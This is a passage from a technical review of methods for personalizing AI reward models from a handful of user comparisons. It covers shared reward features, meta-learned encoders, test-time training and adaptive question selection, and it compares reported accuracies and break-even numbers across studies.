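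In their experiments, accuracy for new raters rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100. The number of comparisons per rater stayed roughly constant, so the total number of comparisons also grew about fivefold. The result agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show how best to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters.

### Learning curves with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues provide the most detailed learning curve. They trained 32 features on comparisons from 60 simulated raters. Each rater had a 70% chance of liking each of the 13 traits. The model had no access to the traits and learned its features from the raters' choices. The researchers then adapted it to 500 new raters. The population baseline was right 62.6% of the time.

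| Adaptation comparisons | Per-person accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The personalized model breaks even with the baseline at between five and ten comparisons. With fewer, it does worse, as one would expect if the new weights start without information about the average rater. The exact break-even number is uncertain because accuracy rises only 4 points between one and five comparisons, then almost 12 points between five and ten, whereas a learning curve normally rises fastest at the start. The gains after 30 comparisons are small, and the 99% confidence interval at 30 is almost 8 points either way, so the data can't show precisely where the curve flattens.

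The researchers also tested whether knowing who made each comparison helps when training the features. They took the 1,024 internal features of the population baseline, which had learned from the same choices without rater labels, and fitted weights to them for each new rater. After ten comparisons, accuracy was 62.9%, almost identical to the baseline's. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without rater labels miss what divides people. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that accuracy stayed near the baseline's because this model had to fit 1,024 weights from ten comparisons, whereas the reward-feature model had to fit 32.

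These raters suit the method well, since each one scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features. In a harder test, the researchers used existing reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, and kept only pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. They trained on all but one rater, then adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the baseline in most cases, a weaker result than with the 13 traits. It had only seven or nine raters to learn from, and the remaining rater's scores might not depend on the same features.

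The number of bits needed to identify a rater doesn't determine accuracy either. UF-P-4 has only four types of rater, so two bits are enough to identify a rater's type. But with two to eight comparisons, the reward-feature model predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, even with all four types in its training data. Information that a rater values honesty adds little accuracy if the model can't predict which answer GPT-4 scored as more honest.

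On the Attributes data, PReF overtook a single shared reward model within five answers from a new rater. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each rater, without shared features. Each of these models needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF. This result measures the benefit of sharing features most directly, because both methods personalize their predictions.

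On the same data, PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61% after 5, 10 and 20 answers, more than 20 points below PReF each time. Shenfeld and colleagues also choose each question using the rater's earlier answers, a technique that a later section covers.

For the simulated PRISM participants, a language model preferred PReF's answers over non-personalized ones 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. It also preferred answers written under the real participants' own chatbot instructions over them 61.9% of the time. But PReF's win rate was only about 10% higher than that of a single shared reward model trained on the same simulated choices, so part of its success came from learning what GPT-4o prefers in general.

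### Conflicting results on PersonalLLM

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,000 new PersonalLLM raters, using nine comparisons from each rater to adapt to that person. When the raters differed most, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of their choices, compared with 86.4% for the population baseline. As the researchers made the raters more alike, the baseline improved and LoRe's advantage fell from 6.9 points to 3.0 (96.1% for LoRe and 93.1% for the baseline).

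The dataset favors LoRe because the raters' weights on the ten reward models are never negative and add up to one, as in LoRe. So the result shows that nine clear comparisons can be enough when the model has the correct form, but it doesn't show that this form fits people's preferences.

Even on this dataset, the advantage disappeared in a second test with a different language model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows accuracy for new raters in the group that differed most.

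| Model | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made model | 76.1% | 58.9% |
| Population baseline | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| PReF | Not tested | 81.1% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | Not tested | 95.1% |

In the second test, PAL, LoRe and PReF all did worse than the population baseline, and the same was true in the two groups of more similar raters. PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of choices by raters in its training data, 13 points more than for new raters. Its features could describe the raters, but the weights it fitted to new raters were poor.

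Lee and colleagues attribute these methods' poor results to fitting each new person separately and producing a single estimate of the weights without measuring its uncertainty. Their own method, in the bottom row, uses patterns shared across people and accounts for uncertainty. Its success supports their explanation, though it differs from the other methods in several ways at once.

Lee and colleagues' stronger baseline also matters. It scored four points higher than Bose and colleagues' baseline despite a much weaker starting model. This may be because Lee and colleagues trained an entire small language model, while Bose and colleagues trained only a linear map on top of a fixed reward model, for both the baseline and LoRe.

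Researchers proposing a method ran each of these experiments, and their own method came out ahead every time. In the summary-length test by Chen and colleagues, who proposed PAL, it scored 91.6% for new raters after ten comparisons, compared with 55.4% for a model without personalization. PAL only equaled the baseline in the experiment by Bose and colleagues and fell below it in the one by Lee and colleagues. The datasets differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but a break-even number from a single paper is weak evidence about a method.

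The length experiment also shows how much accuracy depends on the quality of the features. In a smaller version of PAL, Chen and colleagues froze the language model and trained only two layers on top of it. After the same ten comparisons, its accuracy for new raters was 74.7%, 17 points lower than the larger version's. It scored only 79.5% even for raters in its training data, so more comparisons from each new rater would probably not have closed the gap.

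### How many features to use

Adding a feature lets the model describe a taste it would otherwise miss, but it also adds a weight to estimate from the new person's comparisons. The formulas in the previous section give a rough idea of the trade-off. When choices are near 50/50, estimating d weights from n comparisons adds about 4d/n to the expected squared error of a predicted score gap, or about 4/n per feature. Leaving a feature out adds v, the variance in people's score gaps that comes from that feature. If the weights aren't pulled toward the average, a feature is worth including only if v is greater than 4/n.

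Suppose the most important feature accounts for half the variance between people, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on. Using the population average for everyone gives an error of 1. The table shows the error for different numbers of features.

| Comparisons | 1 feature | 3 features | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 2.03 | 4.00 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
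| 160 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

With 10 comparisons per person, the best number of features is one. It rises to three with 40 comparisons and five with 160. A model with ten features needs 40 comparisons to break even, but it ends up with a lower error than the smaller models if the person keeps answering. A model with one feature breaks even early, but its error cannot fall below 0.50.

Pulling the weights toward the population average greatly reduces the error that extra features add. With the right amount of pull on each weight, the error with ten features and 40 comparisons falls from 1.00 to 0.30, the lowest value in that row. The weight on a minor feature then stays near the average until there is enough evidence to move it. A well-chosen penalty can therefore replace a careful choice of d, but only if the developers know roughly how much people vary on each feature.

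This helps explain how Barreto and colleagues could fit 32 weights from only ten comparisons and still beat the baseline. Their raters never made errors, and the model adapted in a limited number of small steps, which has much the same effect as a penalty on large changes. Although the raters' choices depended on 13 traits, models with 32 or more learned features performed best when the population became more divided. Learned features don't match the true traits exactly, so a model may need several of them to represent one trait.

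Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could have predicted the limit of about six useful features in their PRISM simulation by decomposing the table of choices. The decomposition gives a size for each pattern, and the sizes fell steeply at first and then leveled off at about the sixth. Developers who have a table in which many raters judge the same pairs could use this bend to choose d before training. Bose and colleagues don't need such a table, because they train LoRe with different numbers of features, from 2 to 50, and keep the number that predicts best on held-out comparisons.

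Neither approach measures how many features human taste has. The simulated PRISM participants could differ only in ways that GPT-4o inferred from their profiles, and the number of features that predicts best depends on how much data each person supplies. A developer who expects ten comparisons per person should therefore test with ten per person when choosing the number of features and the strength of any penalty, even if the training raters supplied hundreds.

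## Models trained to adapt from a handful of examples

The methods in the previous section fit each new person's weights separately and can do worse than the population baseline when they have only a few comparisons. Another approach, called meta-learning, is to train a model to adapt to new people. The developer picks a rater from the training data, gives the model a few of that rater's comparisons and scores its predictions on the others. After many rounds with different raters, the model should be able to predict a new person's choices from a few comparisons.

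Some of these methods give the model a person's past choices, or a summary of them, as extra input and keep its parameters fixed. Others change a small number of parameters for each person.

### Turning past choices into a code

Variational preference learning, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, has two parts. An encoder turns a person's past choices into a short list of numbers, the latent code z. A reward model then scores new answers with z as an extra input. The steps are:

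1. A pretrained language model converts each past prompt and answer into numbers.
2. A small network combines the numbers for the chosen and rejected answers into one description of the comparison.
3. An attention layer, which computes weighted averages, merges the descriptions of all the comparisons into a probability distribution for z.
4. The model draws z from this distribution, attaches it to the numbers for a new answer and computes the score r(x, y, z).

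Training adjusts both parts together to minimize

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + KL

The KL term measures how far this person's distribution for z is from a standard distribution shared by everyone. It keeps the two close unless the person's choices are good evidence for moving z's distribution. Adapting to a new person takes only one pass through the encoder, with no fitting.

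In the language experiments, each simulated rater answered two to eight questions from a small fixed pool, like a survey at sign-up. With the language model GPT-2 and a pool of 100 questions, accuracy was 74.8% on UF-P-2, compared with 49.8% for the population baseline, and 61.5% on UF-P-4, compared with 53.5%. As with the reward-feature model, many of the remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of predicting GPT-4's scores. The encoder can learn what each answer to the 100 questions implies, which makes its task easier than it would be with chatbot users, who make comparisons on prompts the encoder has never processed.

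The KL term also creates a risk of posterior collapse. The encoder can reduce the term to zero by producing the same distribution for everyone, which leaves the reward model with no information about the individual. This may have happened in an experiment by Dong and colleagues. On their version of PersonalLLM, the method's accuracy matched the population baseline's to the nearest percentage point for each of the eight raters.

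### Predicting missing scores

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, designed a method to predict how groups of people answer opinion surveys, but it works the same way for individuals. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, takes the past choices and the new answers together, without a separate code. Each past answer comes with the person's score for it, and each new answer comes with a placeholder for the score. The transformer uses the past answers, in any order, to fill in the missing scores.

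In each training round, group preference optimization picks a group at random, splits its data into known and hidden scores at a random point, and trains the transformer to predict the hidden ones. The number of known scores therefore ranges from one to all but one. Variational preference learning was trained on at most eight comparisons at a time, so only group preference optimization was trained on long histories as well as short ones.

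Dong and colleagues tested this method on new PersonalLLM raters with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons. They compared it with two simple alternatives. One finds the existing rater whose preferences are most similar to the new rater's and uses that rater's reward model. The other trains the population baseline further on the new rater's comparisons for one pass.

| Model | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
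|---|---|---|---|
| Population baseline | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar rater | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Baseline with further training | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group preference optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Separate model trained on the full data | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Group preference optimization had already passed its break-even number at 30 comparisons, the fewest tested. It stopped improving at 100, but by then it matched models trained separately for each rater on the full data, so there may have been little room to improve. Further training made the baseline slightly worse, even with 300 comparisons. A model trained to predict the average rater isn't necessarily a good starting point for learning about one rater.

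Other results from the same study make the 83% look less reliable. Group preference optimization's accuracy ranged from 46% to 84% across the eight PersonalLLM raters, so its score on new raters depends heavily on who they are. On P-SOUPS, the method stayed between 49% and 51% even with 50,000 training comparisons, while separate models for each rater reached 80%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the strong disagreement among P-SOUPS raters. Having only six raters may also matter, because they provide very few examples of how people can differ.

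### Why a fixed encoder can stop improving

On the Attributes data, Shenfeld and colleagues found that variational preference learning scored 80% after both ten and twenty answers. PReF, which refits its weights as answers arrive, rose from 83% to 85%. PReF also chooses its questions, so refitting may not explain the whole difference, but there are good reasons to expect an encoder to level off before a method that refits.

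An encoder has to learn how much to trust a person's choices, and it learns this from the numbers of comparisons in its training. In the earlier example with six features, t = 1 and k = 24, the personal estimate deserves a share of n/(n + 24). That is 17% after 5 comparisons and 81% after 100. Suppose an encoder trained only on sets of five comparisons always gives the personal estimate a share s of 17%. Its expected squared error is then

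(1 − s)² × t² + s² × 4d/n

The table compares this error with the error of a model that updates the share correctly. Using the population average for everyone gives an error of 1.

| Comparisons | Share stays at 17% | Share grows with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

With the fixed share, going from 20 to 100 comparisons barely reduces the error, and no amount of data brings it below 0.68. A real encoder is more flexible, but if it was never given more than eight comparisons in training, it has not been trained to handle 100. Accuracy is affected less than squared error, and mainly on pairs where a person's own taste has to outweigh a taste that most people share.

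Refitting avoids this problem because each new comparison adds a term to the loss, while the penalty that pulls the weights toward their starting point stays the same size. The data therefore count for more as they accumulate. Refitting also compares the model's predictions with the person's actual choices and adjusts the weights until no further change reduces the loss. An encoder computes z in one pass, without testing whether z predicts the choices it was computed from. If the training raters never differed in their taste for humor, nothing in training would have led the encoder to represent that taste in z. A refitted model can still learn that taste, provided one of its shared features captures humor.

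### Past choices in the prompt

The simplest way to use a person's past choices is to paste them into a language model's prompt and ask which new answer the person would prefer. Early results with simulated raters were poor. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a rater's comparisons, and both models predicted new choices at close to chance. The models date from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Dong and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model the three past comparisons whose prompts were most similar to the new one. It scored between 48% and 51% on PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS.

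A model trained to use such examples can still fail to predict choices on new prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained two small language models, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, to predict choices with four past comparisons in the prompt. On UF-P-2, the larger model's accuracy on its training data was 99.8% with the past comparisons and 49.6% without them, so it was clearly using them. On new prompts, however, it scored only 51.9%.

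To test whether the models relied on the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, Wang and colleagues took cases the models had predicted correctly and swapped the labels in some of the past comparisons. They kept only swaps after which every rater consistent with the new labels would prefer the other answer, so a model that relied on the labels should have changed its prediction every time. On average, the models did so only 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing which questions a rater had answered before. Explicitly telling the smaller model to pay attention to the labels raised its rate of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

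*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization) also trains a language model on a few labeled choices from each person, but on a far larger scale, using more than a million preferences generated by language models. The model can first describe the person and then use that description to write an answer. Cai and colleagues note that FSPO trains the language model directly instead of training a separate reward model. In tests with up to 1,500 simulated people, a judge preferred its personalized answers 87% of the time. According to the paper, the training would transfer to real people only if the simulated people were varied and each one was consistent.

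Each comparison adds a question and two answers to the prompt. If answers average 300 words, five comparisons add about 3,000 words and a hundred add 60,000, not counting the questions. A hundred comparisons may not fit, and if they do, the model has to find what is relevant in a very long text.

### Written summaries of a person

A summary shortens the prompt by replacing most of the choices with a description of what they have in common. In SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, a language model proposes reasons for each of the person's choices and turns them into a persona, a short description of the person's tastes. It then adds the most informative past choices to the prompt. The person's real choices serve as a check on the persona, because a good one should predict them correctly. PLUS, by Hyunji Nam and colleagues, also trains the model that writes the summary.

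Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, designed summaries that a model can update as choices arrive. The model takes the old summary and the latest choices and writes a new summary, so it never has to process the full history again. They trained it in two stages:

1. A language model wrote several draft summaries of a person's early choices, each aimed at predicting one later choice without being told the outcome. The researchers discarded drafts that led to wrong predictions and had a model merge the rest. Their own model then learned to write summaries like the merged ones.
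2. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its summary led a second language model to predict the person's next choice. An early summary also earned credit for the success of later summaries built on it, so the model had a reason to keep details that might matter later.

Tests on P-SOUPS raters show how much the form of the input can matter. In every row of the table, Qwen3-8B makes the final prediction without a separate reasoning step.

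| What Qwen3-8B receives | Informativeness | Style | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past choices themselves | 46.8% | 42.3% | 38.3% |
| Summary by Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 75.1% | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| Summary by the trained model, full history at once | 78.1% | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Summary by the trained model, updated in stages | 76.6% | 80.3% | 78.5% |

Qwen3-8B did worse than chance when given the past choices directly. It did far better with a summary of them, even one it had written itself. But it wrote the summary with its reasoning mode on and made the direct predictions with that mode off, so part of the improvement may come from the reasoning. Special training added little on these raters, and so did using a larger model to write the summaries. With summaries by DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, accuracy was 72.6%, 85.7% and 82.3%.

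P-SOUPS also suits summaries unusually well, because a phrase such as "prefers short answers" fully describes a rater's setting on one dimension. A trade-off, such as how much length a person will accept for more detail, would be harder to put into words.

The fifth comparison can change a summary a lot, for example by showing that the person liked the earlier answers for their tone and not their length. By the 20th, most comparisons will confirm what the summary already contains. The 100th helps only if it leads the model to rewrite part of the summary, and the model can't recover a detail that an earlier update dropped. The trained model scored between 1.5 and 6 points lower when it updated in stages than when it processed the full history at once.

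### Scoring with a persona and similar people

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit scoring scheme to the persona. The model first writes a description of the person that is tailored to the current question, then lists weighted criteria and scores each answer. Someone who wants brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation can therefore have different criteria in each case.

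The researchers first trained the model on examples written by OpenAI's o3, after filtering out poor ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for ranking the two answers correctly and, with half as much weight, for criteria that matched the person's stated preferences. In the last stage, they gradually added harder comparisons.

Because one written analysis can misjudge a person, the model can write several and average their scores. It can also borrow from other people. The researchers group people by the similarity of their personas, and the model scores each answer again using the past choices of the most similar people in the person's group. The final score is

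score = average over m analyses of this person + average over n similar people

With m = 16 and n = 8, for example, the model writes 24 analyses. It uses three of the person's past choices, selected at random, because adding a fourth brought no improvement on Chatbot Arena-Personalized. Any comparisons beyond three therefore only enlarge the set it draws from. The extra computation makes better use of a few choices, but it can't recover information from the ones left out.

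### Starting weights that need only one step

Cai and colleagues return to personal weights on shared features, but train the starting point. In Meta Reward Modeling, an inner loop adapts the weights to one rater, and an outer loop improves the place where the inner loop begins. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a few raters and give each the same starting weights, w0.
2. Split each rater's comparisons into a small set for adapting (10% in their experiments) and a large set for testing.
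3. Inner loop: change the rater's weights by one gradient step on the small set.
4. Outer loop: measure the loss on the large set with the adapted weights, then change w0 and the shared features to reduce it.

The outer loop therefore searches for starting weights that predict well *after* the step. These weights may differ from the average of the training raters' weights.

For the weighted sum, the step itself is short enough to write out. Let x_i be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer in comparison i, and let p_i = sigmoid(w0 · x_i) be the probability that the starting weights gave to the actual choice. Then

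w = w0 + α × Σ (1 − p_i) × x_i

where α is the step size. Suppose there are two features, w0 is (0.5, 0.5) and α is 0.4. A person chooses an answer that is 1 higher on the first feature and 1 lower on the second. The starting weights gave this choice a 50% chance, so the weights move by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 each, to (0.7, 0.3). The predicted chance of the same choice rises to 60%. If the starting weights had already given the choice a 90% chance, the weights would have moved only a fifth as far.

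In the formula, a single step calculates every p_i from the starting weights, so the 100th comparison moves the weights without using anything learned from the other 99. If long answers are usually formal, the step also moves the weights for both length and formality, even when the person cares only about length. Repeated steps would correct both problems and eventually reach the ordinary fit from the previous section. One step is thus a good approximation with 5 comparisons, and repeated steps become more valuable with 20 or 100. Cai and colleagues allow for several steps but use one in their experiments. They also use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, so the distance moved does not grow with the number of comparisons as it does in the formula.

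The outer loop gives more weight to raters whose choices the adapted model still predicts poorly. It multiplies each rater's loss L by sigmoid((L − τ)/γ), where γ is 0.5 and τ is a threshold, which in most experiments is the median loss of the raters in that round. A rater whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Without this weighting, the model's starting weights could suit the majority at the expense of people with unusual tastes.

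### Writing the choices into the model

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, a form of test-time training, also changes parameters for each person, but inside the language model. In some layers, a matrix W converts an intermediate list of numbers, k, into the layer's output. The method runs the chosen and rejected answers of each past comparison through the model separately, takes k at the end of each answer and makes the update

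W_new = W_old + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

where η is a step size and v is a direction that the model derives from its own scoring layer. The ᵀ turns the difference into a row, so that its product with v is a matrix of the same shape as W. The model then scores new answers with the updated matrix, and the past choices no longer need to be in the prompt. In a single layer, the update changes a new answer's score in proportion to

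Σ (k_chosen − k_rejected) · k_new

so an answer gains if the model represents it similarly to the answers the person chose, and loses if it resembles the ones they rejected. As in Meta Reward Modeling, the researchers train the whole model to predict well after these updates.

Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of this sum, so the model can't ignore the labels as models given the choices in the prompt did. In the label-swapping test, it changed its prediction 78% of the time, compared with 14% for those models. It was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

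The update has no factor of 1 − p, so a choice the model already predicted counts as much as a surprising one. Each comparison adds its own term, however many came before it. If a person's choices all point the same way, the personal part of the score will be 25 times as large after 100 comparisons as after four, and could outweigh what the model learned from everyone else. A smaller η for longer histories might prevent this, but Wang and colleagues tested only four comparisons per rater.

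The table shows their results with the larger language model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population baseline | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.4% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
| Group preference optimization | 50.8% | 56.6% | 50.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
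| Test-time training | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

The two methods that change parameters for each rater did best on all three datasets. This supports adapting parameters, although the researchers were again testing their own method against others. The scores also cover few new people. The UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 raters are of the same types as in training, and half of the PersonalLLM test comparisons come from raters in the training data.

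Variational preference learning scored 50.2% on UF-P-2 here, but about 75% in its developers' experiments. Posterior collapse would explain the lower score, but the language models and training data also differed. Group preference optimization scored 50.1% on this version of PersonalLLM, but 83% with 30 comparisons in the study by Dong and colleagues. These two scores can't be plotted on the same learning curve because the population baseline was 50% in one study and 74% in the other. One study stopped at four comparisons and the other began at 30, so neither tested the range from 5 to 20, where a new chatbot user would most need the model to start working.

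## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The choice of questions matters when a chatbot can ask a new user only five to 20. If two responses differ only in length, the user's preference between them gives no information about their taste in humor, and a second pair like it adds little new information about length. Active learning, which chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers, can reduce the number of comparisons a model needs, but the reduction is much larger with simulated raters than with people.

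### How PReF chooses a pair

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts with shared features it has already learned and a random first pair. It then repeats five steps:

1. Fit the personal weights to all the answers so far.
2. Add up how much those answers reveal about the weights, in a matrix H.
3. Invert H. The result is an uncertainty matrix, which shows how far the weights could still be off in each direction.
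4. Find the direction of greatest uncertainty, v.
5. Generate one answer with features close to v/2 and another with features close to −v/2, so that the two differ along v, and ask the person to choose.

The matrix in the second step is

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where x is the list of feature differences in a past pair and p is the predicted probability of choosing the first answer. The sum is the Fisher information from the earlier section. The term βI comes from the penalty on large weights and keeps the uncertainty finite before the first answer.

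Suppose there are two features, length and formality, and β is 0.25, so each weight starts with a variance of 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat every choice as close to 50/50, so that p(1 − p) is 0.25.

The first pair, chosen at random, compares a somewhat longer and more formal answer with a shorter and more casual one, with x = (0.5, 0.5). It raises the diagonal entries of H from 0.25 to 0.3125 and the other entries from 0 to 0.0625. The person's choice gives some evidence about whether they like long, formal answers, but none about which quality matters more. The next pair therefore compares a long, casual answer with a short, formal one.

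| Question | Difference in length and formality | Variance, long and formal together | Variance, long against formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 (random) | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 (chosen) | 0.7, −0.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 (chosen) | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The third question returns to the first direction because the random pair differed less than the chosen one and left more uncertainty. Three pairs like the first would have left variances of 1.6 and 4.0, and the model still couldn't have distinguished a preference for length from a preference for formality.

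With simulated raters, 15 comparisons chosen this way predicted preferences as well as more than 40 random ones. Choosing pairs helps when the options in random pairs are too similar or when random pairs keep testing the same features. Random pairs would be just as informative on average if their options differed as much as those in chosen pairs and the differences were spread evenly across all directions. Information grows with the square of the difference, so chosen pairs whose options differ 1.6 times as much as those in random pairs would be enough to explain a saving of this size.

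PReF's rule selects pairs by how uncertain their score gap is, but doesn't account for how predictable the person's choice is. Two pairs can have equally uncertain gaps even though the model predicts a 50% chance that the person will choose the first option in one pair and a 90% chance in the other. The 50% pair carries 2.8 times as much information, but PReF ranks them equally.

### Chosen and random questions with people

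Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested a method for choosing questions on 960 people recruited online. The method, UserAlign, looks for the best answer to a single request in a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images. Each question compares the current favorite with the answer that could beat it by the most under the weights not yet ruled out. UserAlign assumes every choice is free of error, so it discards all weights that contradict any choice.

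Half the participants followed their own tastes. The table shows how often they preferred the final selection to the model's default answer.

| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food suggestions | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

For food, five chosen comparisons did slightly better than ten random ones. But each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so this is weak evidence that choosing comparisons halves the number needed. Most of the benefit came from asking for any comparisons, since an answer picked at random from the pool won only about 43% of the time. Chosen pairs had a larger advantage, 6 to 11 points, among participants who played an assigned character. A short written character probably produces more consistent choices than a person's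 own taste, which suits a method that assumes no errors in those choices.

UserAlign starts over with each request, so these results don't show how well the answers would predict choices on other prompts. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) tested that with app screens instead of text in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of screens. The researchers treated each person in turn as new and modeled that person's taste as a weighted mix of the other 19 people's tastes. All 19 start with equal weight, and each answer shifts weight toward the people who would have given the same answer. The next question is the one that should narrow the mix most.

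The equal mixture predicted 61.1% of choices before any questions and 62.1% after eight chosen comparisons. The other methods tested, including one that gave the same eight comparisons to GPT-5.2, scored 60% or less, below the equal mixture with no personal data. Better questions can't change the fact that a new person isn't a copy of any of the 19 people in the mixture, even though eight answers are in principle more than enough to single out one of them, which takes 4.2 bits. The study did not test random questions, so it doesn't show how much of the one-point gain came from the choice of questions.

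### Predicting what the system never asked

A person's tastes are often related, so one answer can reveal something about several others. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies on this, called CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation). Bose also led the LoRe project, but the two methods are separate. CAPE asks for ratings, not comparisons. A user rates a criterion, such as "conversational tone", from 1 to 5 or replies that they have no strong preference. With six possible replies, one question can yield up to 2.6 bits of information.

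Before serving any users, CAPE uses complete sets of ratings to fit a small regression for each criterion that predicts its rating from the others. Each time a new user replies, CAPE updates its prediction for every other criterion and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then asks about either the criterion with the most uncertain rating or the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the others, depending on which rule worked better in validation. After five questions, it passes a full set of predicted ratings to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

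In one example, two users gave opposite ratings to conversational tone. CAPE next asked the user who liked it about humor and the user who disliked it about formal definitions. A questioning model trained by reinforcement learning asked both users the same five questions.

Language models simulated all the users, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. In the table, 0 is the score for an answer written without any information about the user, and 100 is the score for one written with the user's true ratings.

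| Subject | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

CAPE leads reinforcement learning by 12 points, but the population average already leads reinforcement learning by seven with no questions. This head start also inflates CAPE's savings in questions. To match CAPE, reinforcement learning needed 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics, seven times as many in medicine and more than 15 times as many in the other two subjects, where it scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. In both of those subjects, the population average beat reinforcement learning's five-question score, so much of that ratio reflects CAPE's starting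 point.

The choice of questions contributed little. Five chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the population average and a perfect score, and five random ones closed 21%. A sixth random question made up the difference. What the model inferred from each reply, using learned links between criteria, mattered far more on this test. When Bose and colleagues removed those links, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked.

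### The same questions for everyone

If adaptive choice saves only one question, a fixed questionnaire may be good enough. Developers can check its questions in advance. A fixed questionnaire also produces the overlapping data that PReF needs to learn its features, because everyone judges the same answers.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) shows how to personalize a preference model without data from other people. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire and proposes 20 features, such as how playful an answer is. A small language model scores every answer on each feature, and the system fits 20 weights to one person's choices. Each question offers three or four answers instead of two. Picking the best of four gives up to two bits of information and the results of three comparisons, so 16 such questions give 48 comparisons, although these are not independent.

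GPT-4o also supplied the choices, playing ten fantasy characters and eight chatbot users with different tastes in expertise, detail and tone. With 50 questions per chatbot user, the method picked the preferred answer out of four 75% of the time, versus 72% for a separate reward model trained on each user's choices. Its accuracy held up with only 16 questions. That is encouraging for a method with 20 weights, but three bits of information are enough to tell the eight users apart. Thonet and colleagues did not include a population baseline in this test, so we can't get a break-even number from it.

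### What a system can know before the first comparison

A new user may have stated their age and country, described their tastes or given an instruction such as "be brief". The formulas from the earlier section can convert this information into comparisons. Suppose it explains a share s of the differences between people's weights. Its value is then

k × s/(1 − s)

comparisons, where k is the number at which personal data and the population average are equally good. If the information explains the same share of every weight, this head start stays the same however many comparisons follow.

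| Share of differences explained | Worth if k = 24 | Worth if k = 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 comparisons | 5 comparisons |
| 20% | 6 comparisons | 24 comparisons |
| 50% | 24 comparisons | 96 comparisons |

The same description is worth more when people differ less, because each comparison then reveals less about how a person departs from the average.

Nobody has measured s directly for chatbot preferences, and the available experiments indicate it only roughly. In the PRISM simulation, five comparisons with PReF helped more than participants' own chatbot instructions did. An instruction therefore seems to be worth fewer than five comparisons, although part of PReF's lead came from learning the judge's general taste.

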